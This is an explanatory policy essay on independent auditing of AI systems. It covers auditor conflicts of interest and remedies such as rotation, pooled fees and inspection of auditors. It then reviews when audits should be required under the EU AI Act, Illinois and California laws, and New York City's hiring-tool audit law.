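Audits can be useful even when the client pays. In 2011 Michael Minnis studied privately held American companies, many of which can choose whether to have an audit. Those with audited accounts paid lower interest on their loans, and their accounts predicted future cash flows better. Companies that choose an audit may be better run in the first place, so the audit may not explain all of the difference. Still, lenders, who have their own money at risk, gave audited figures more weight.

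The best evidence on safety comes from inspectors who are not paid by the company they inspect. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported that California workplaces that received random government safety inspections later had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces. This shows that outside checks can prevent harm, but it does not show that an auditor paid by the company would do as well.

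Who pays for an audit seems to affect what auditors report. In 2016 Jodi Short, Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when they had audited the same factory before. These arrangements were not random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding about two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

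An auditor paid by the developer can be objective enough to be useful, but readers should expect its report to favour the developer where the evidence is ambiguous. Having a second body repeat some of the work would reduce this bias, most of all where results are measurable.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

If an outside body assigns the auditor, a developer can't choose a lenient one. A random draw worked in Gujarat because any certified firm could take the same readings. Far fewer people can evaluate an advanced AI model. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people to do it. Most of those organisations concentrate on one kind of risk, so a random draw could easily send a question about biological weapons to experts on deception.

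Pooled fees break the financial link between developer and auditor. Developers pay into a common fund, perhaps through a levy, and the fund pays the auditor. But a flat fee gives the auditor no reason to work hard unless someone checks the results. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, agents on a fixed fee still favoured their clients, so it probably also matters whom auditors think they are working for.

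Mandatory rotation brings in a new auditor who has no past decisions to defend. America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead partner to change every five years, but lets the company keep the same audit firm. But a new auditor knows less about the client. A 2015 study of mandatory rotation in Italy, led by Mara Cameran, found that audits were worse in the first three years after a change than in later years. Rotation isn't enough by itself, since Gujarat already required it when 29% of readings were false.

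Banning auditors from consulting for their clients stops them from using an audit to win other work. Sarbanes-Oxley banned many consulting services but left out tax advice. Accountants object that consulting teaches them how a client's business works, which helps them to audit it. An AI evaluator could similarly argue that the person who found a weakness may be the best person to fix it. But the evaluator would then have to judge its own repair a year later.

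A related rule limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues give 10% or 15% as typical limits in other fields. If every client paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and ten to stay within 10%. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a specialist auditor would struggle to find enough clients.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. An auditor who hopes to work for the client has a reason to please it, and a short wait may not change that. A long wait would exclude many people who understand advanced AI, since they often come from the companies being audited. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical jobs on an audit without leading it.

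Auditor liability lets people who relied on an audit claim compensation. After the PIP case, notified bodies may not be able to blame a maker's fraud if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. But the case also shows that this remedy is slow. Moore and colleagues doubt that a distant, uncertain lawsuit can outweigh a client's displeasure today. Auditors who fear lawsuits might also promise to check less.

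It would be better in one respect if insurers paid for audits instead of developers, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $200 million or $20 billion. An insurer may also be lenient to win customers, as an auditor might.

Finally, a public body can inspect the auditors, as the PCAOB does. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and more doubts about clients' survival, than auditors whose governments kept inspectors out. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. But the inspector can itself come under political pressure, and the blog post about the PCAOB suggests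 this may have happened.

### What AI audits had adopted by late 2026

Most of these remedies applied to some AI products by late 2026, mainly through laws written for medical devices or online platforms. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, also requires notified bodies to make surprise visits at least once every five years. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms.

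| Remedy | Where it applied to AI |
|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | The FDA assigns its own staff to review medical AI |
| Pooled fees | Makers of medical AI pay fees set under federal law into the FDA's budget |
| Rotation | In the EU, a medical device maker's lead auditor normally changes after three years, and a large platform's audit firm after ten |
| Ban on consulting | EU notified bodies may not advise the makers they assess |
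| Cooling-off | A large platform's auditor may not sell it related services for 12 months before or after the audit |
| Auditor liability | EU notified bodies must carry liability insurance |
| Insurers | The AI Underwriting Company links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard |
| Inspection of auditors | National authorities monitor EU notified bodies |

Leading general-purpose AI companies had adopted much less. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and Transluce, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires that an evaluator's pay not depend on its findings and that the evaluator disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Anthropic also bars evaluators from holding equity. Brundage and colleagues had called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that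 don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still choosing their own evaluators.

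## Which systems should need an outside audit, and what does the law require?

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose their own evaluators in 2026 partly because no law yet required an outside audit of their models. Legislators who want to require audits have to decide which systems to cover. Most machine learning software does things like sorting photographs or filtering spam, and auditing all of it would waste the time of the few qualified auditors.

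### Four tests for requiring an audit

1. How bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it? An employer can reconsider a wrongly rejected applicant, but nobody can reverse a death.
2. How many people does the system affect? A radiologist who overlooks one kind of tumour puts one clinic's patients at risk. A program with the same weakness overlooks that tumour everywhere it runs.
3. Can the people affected notice an error? If they can, complaints will expose a fault quickly and cheaply.
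4. Does the developer bear the cost of its errors? If it does, it already has a reason to pay for an audit.

A simple calculation shows how the tests fit together. Let *q* be the chance that a finished product still has a serious fault, and *s* the chance that an audit finds it. Let *H* be the cost of the harm the fault would do before someone else noticed it, and *C* the cost of the audit, including delay. If the developer fixes whatever the auditor finds, the audit is worth having when *qsH* is greater than *C*. The first three tests all affect *H*. The fourth concerns *b*, the share of the harm that the developer itself would pay for. A developer that considers only its own costs will buy an audit if *qsbH* is greater than *C*, so a legal duty is most useful when

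*qsbH* < *C* < *qsH*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system that reads mammograms has a 10% chance of a serious fault, an audit would find half of such faults, and an undiscovered fault would do £20 million of harm. The audit would prevent £1 million of harm on average, so it would be well worth a price of £300,000. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the audit would save the developer just £100,000, which is less than its price. Nobody knows *q* or *s* precisely for real products, so the calculation is better for comparing systems than for setting a legal cut-off.

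| System | Typical serious harm | Who is exposed | Can they notice an error? | Does the developer bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Death or injury | Passengers and everyone nearby | A crash, yes; a near miss, often not | Largely, through lawsuits, recalls and lost permits |
| Mammogram reader | Late diagnosis of cancer | Every woman screened | Rarely, and perhaps years later | Seldom |
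| Hiring filter | A lost job | Applicants to every employer using it | Almost never | Seldom |
| Film recommender | A wasted evening | Millions of viewers | Immediately | Yes, when viewers cancel |

The driverless car and the mammogram reader should both need an audit. A car company already has a strong incentive to be careful, because a single badly handled crash can destroy it, as happened to Cruise. The car should be audited mainly because the harm can be severe and because it may have dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. A company whose software misses cancers may never hear about them, so the last two tests make an even stronger case for auditing the mammogram reader than for auditing the car.

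The hiring filter is a closer call. A rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere, but not if the other employers use the same filter, and applicants have no way to compare their treatment with anyone else's. An audit of rejection rates is also fairly cheap, since the employer already has most of the data. The film recommender fails three of the four tests, and its large audience isn't enough to justify an audit. (A video app for young children might be different, since they are less able to recognise harm.)

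### Who assesses high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires an outside assessment of only some high-risk systems, though press reports often say it requires one for all of them. The Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 43 determines the conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

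| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, courts and elections | The maker alone |
| Annex III, point 1: biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker alone if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
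| Annex I, Section A: medical devices, lifts, toys and other products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |
| Annex I, Section B: cars, aircraft, machinery and others | Outside Article 43; the product's own law applies |

For points 2 to 8, Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control", which does not involve a notified body (Springlex, 2024). A hiring filter comes under point 4, so its maker can assess it without an outsider. Makers of biometric systems can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if they have applied the standards (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 43*). If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

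Internal control is self-certification. The maker checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, confirms that its development process matches that documentation, and then signs a declaration. National authorities can still investigate later and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, largely keeps this division between self-assessment and outside assessment. It also confirms that a product does not need assessment by a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI. If the product's safety law lets makers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

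Mammogram software will still need a certificate from a notified body, as it does under the Medical Device Regulation, but the AI Act will give that body stronger powers. The body can have full access to the training and test data where relevant, and it must run its own tests if the maker's do not satisfy it. It can also examine the trained model when other methods have failed. If it finds that the product does not comply, it must refuse the certificate, and the maker can't legally sell the product. If the training data caused the failure, the maker has to retrain the model before applying again.

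These powers could have helped with the faults researchers found in Scotland and Switzerland, but they will take effect late. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to Annex III uses in August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because standards bodies and national authorities were behind schedule. A system already on sale by then needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A mammogram reader launched in early 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years under the Medical Device Regulation alone. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

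The European Commission must also decide by August 2027 where the AI Act duplicates product laws, and limit the Act's requirements there without reducing the overall level of protection.

Cars are in Section B, so most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. An authority must already approve a driverless car's design under vehicle law, and the EU will add the AI Act's requirements to that law over time. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B too, and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

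A film recommender is not high-risk under the AI Act. The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act would cover the recommendations on a site like YouTube, but a streaming service that only shows films it has licensed is not a platform under that law.

### American state laws, the British plan and ISO/IEC 42006

The table compares who must have an audit and what happens after a bad one.

| Rule | Who must have an audit | Who may carry it out | What a bad result triggers |
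|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The largest AI developers, yearly from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Publication with redactions; the state may sue over the underlying breach |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors can apply to the state for a special designation | Nothing automatic, but courts can consider the audit |
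| California AB 1405 | Nobody | From 2029, only auditors on a state register | Nothing for the developer |
| British assurance plan | Nobody | Anyone, with voluntary professional certification planned | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Nobody, unless they want a certificate | Certification bodies | The company gets no certificate, or loses the one it has |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools, yearly | An auditor with no part in making or using the tool | Publication; the employer can keep using the tool |

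Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the law firm Skadden. The governor signed the law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers. It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It would not cover a system that reads mammograms and misses 50 cancers over a year.

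The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive files on its premises and can restrict their notes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

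An important weakness of the law is that a company could choose lax safety thresholds, follow them faithfully, and pass its audit. The developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the framework and met the related publication duties. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the text limits it to the section on frameworks and transparency, which does not include the duty to report serious incidents.

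The Act punishes developers for failing to follow their own framework or failing to commission the audit, but a bad audit report is not itself punishable. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue, and the Act expressly entitles that office only to the redacted report.

California instead started by regulating auditors. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits of the largest models. On 9 September 2026, he signed two bills about auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

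SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or run an AI system. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An IVO can lose its designation for reasons including conflicts of interest and misleading reports.

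An earlier draft of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified AI. That would have given companies a strong reason both to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. Under the version that became law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a developer can use a good audit in its defence, but the injured person can still win.

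From January 2029, AB 1405 will ban unregistered auditors from auditing the controls companies use to comply with state AI law. The signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from evaluating their own work, and bars anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months from working on the audit. Each report must describe what the auditor could not examine. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company, but the final law bans job-seeking only during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead.

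Virginia is at an earlier stage. It has told a legislative commission to study how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and gave evidence on the California bills.

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, sets out a plan to build a profession of AI auditors, but it does not require anyone to have an audit. The government promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a group of experts who would write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need, as steps towards certifying individuals. It also considered accrediting firms but thought it too early, because standards for AI assurance were still immature.

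ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. That earlier standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, for instance by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. The general rules for certification bodies already bar them from certifying a management system within two years of advising on it, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds a requirement for AI expertise. These safeguards are useful, but the certificate covers only the company's management, so it isn't evidence of how well a particular model performs, such as whether it finds 85% of cancers.

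### What happened in New York City

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool.

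The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio for women is 0.70. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish the 0.70 result and keep using the tool.

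The audit also doesn't test whether the tool works. A program that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 and pass easily, but would be useless for finding good employees. The required figures cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

Few employers seem to have published an audit report or the required notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and 13 of the notices.

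The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether they are covered. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. An employer whose recruiters look at each score before deciding can conclude that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

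Nearly all the audits researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result had good reason to stop using the tool, or decide it was exempt, rather than publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are in general.

Enforcement was weak too. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's department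 had found one. The possible breaches are unproven, but the gap suggests that the department was missing a lot.

The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller's office that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants can't easily report these employers, because they often don't know that software has screened them. A law that depends on complaints therefore works badly for systems whose errors people can't see.

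The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that New York's law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A better law would define coverage by what the tool does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, and require exempt employers to file a short explanation. New York's experience is strong evidence against letting companies decide privately whether they need an audit, but much weaker evidence against audits themselves, because so few employers published one.

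### Objections to compulsory audits

Opponents of mandates argue that standards are not ready. At a hearing on a draft of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and ways to judge auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The EU's delay shows that the problem is real. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes benefits of outside assessment but adds that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build.

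Audit standards are more mature for some products than for others. Researchers have measured the sensitivity of cancer screening for decades, and an auditor can already test a system that reads mammograms on new images. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a general-purpose model might help someone build a biological weapon. A legislature could require pass-or-fail audits for mammogram systems and, for the weapons risk, require developers to give experts access and publish the experts' findings. Waiting for perfect standards would also slow progress towards them, because auditors develop methods partly by doing audits.

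A mandate can also create more work than auditors can handle. In 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines under its new medical device rules to 2027 and 2028, partly because notified bodies could not process all the applications in time. A long queue can keep good products from patients, and it pressures auditors to hurry. Legislators can reduce the problem by starting with the riskiest products, as Illinois did by covering only very large developers. They can also announce the requirement early enough for auditors to hire and train people.

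Audits cost small companies proportionately more. A $200,000 audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $2 million a year, but only 0.04% of the revenue of one earning $500 million. The European Commission expected lower costs, estimating in its 2021 impact assessment that outside verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 to the cost of a typical high-risk system. But it made that estimate before the final requirements or standards existed, and €7,500 would not pay for much testing of a system that reads mammograms.

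A small company's software can miss as many cancers as a large one's. Exempting small companies from audits would be simple, but basing the requirement on how many people a product affects would be safer. A public screening programme could also keep one set of test images for all makers, which would spread the cost. The EU lets smaller companies submit simpler documents but does not exempt them from assessment.

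The most worrying objection is that an audit can make people less careful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of products have a serious fault, and an audit catches half of those without failing any good product. Among products that pass, the share with a serious fault is

0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 5.3%.

A pass therefore roughly halves the risk. If a hospital treats a pass as proof of safety and stops monitoring the software, patients could be worse off than with no audit. Companies may also learn to do only what the checklist requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public.

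AB 1405, a California law, requires auditors to report the limits of each audit to the company but does not require those limits to be published. Disclosing them would help only if buyers could read them. Laws can also keep the developer and the hospital responsible after a system passes an audit, which is the main advantage of California's final rule on lawsuits over the immunity in the first draft.

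### Inspection, liability and disclosure

Government inspectors do not need to please the companies they inspect, and they can have powers that a private auditor lacks. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can inspect the premises of companies within its jurisdiction and order them to give access to their systems. It can appoint outside experts to help. Its jurisdiction includes systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

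But a public body also needs skilled staff, and New York City's department has struggled to identify the systems it regulates. Inspectors can hire private auditors for technical work while keeping control over their appointment and pay. For driverless cars, where an agency can suspend a permit, this is probably better than letting each company commission its own audit.

Liability raises *b*, the developer's share of the harm. In the earlier example, the developer would buy the £300,000 audit once its share exceeded 30%, even if no law required it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive strengthens liability for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

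Liability law works well for driverless cars because a crash has an identifiable victim, a known time and a recording. It works poorly for software that reads mammograms, because a woman whose cancer appears two years later may be unable to show that the software should have caught it. The new directive covers injury and damage to property, but not a lost job. Discrimination law can sometimes fill that gap. In 2025 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim against Workday, a hiring software company, on behalf of a large group of applicants. A lawsuit like that can expose a company's records, but only after someone suspects a problem and has the money to sue or a lawyer willing to take the case.

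Compulsory disclosure is the cheapest alternative to an outside audit. Illinois and New York give developers of the largest models 72 hours to report a serious incident, and California gives them 15 days. Disclosure is most useful when it lets someone else do the checking, as IIHS did with Waymo's mileage figures. Requiring other companies to report their driverless mileage would make them just as easy to check, at almost no cost.

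For hiring filters, disclosure might achieve much of what New York wanted from audits. Every large employer could report how many applicants from each group it considered and rejected at each stage, whatever software it used. Employers would then have no reason to argue about whether the audit law covers a tool, though someone would still need to check a sample of the figures.

Disclosure would help less with systems that read mammograms, because a maker can't disclose missed cancers it doesn't know about. A national screening programme could check for missed cancers itself before buying a system, as long as it had the staff and published the results.
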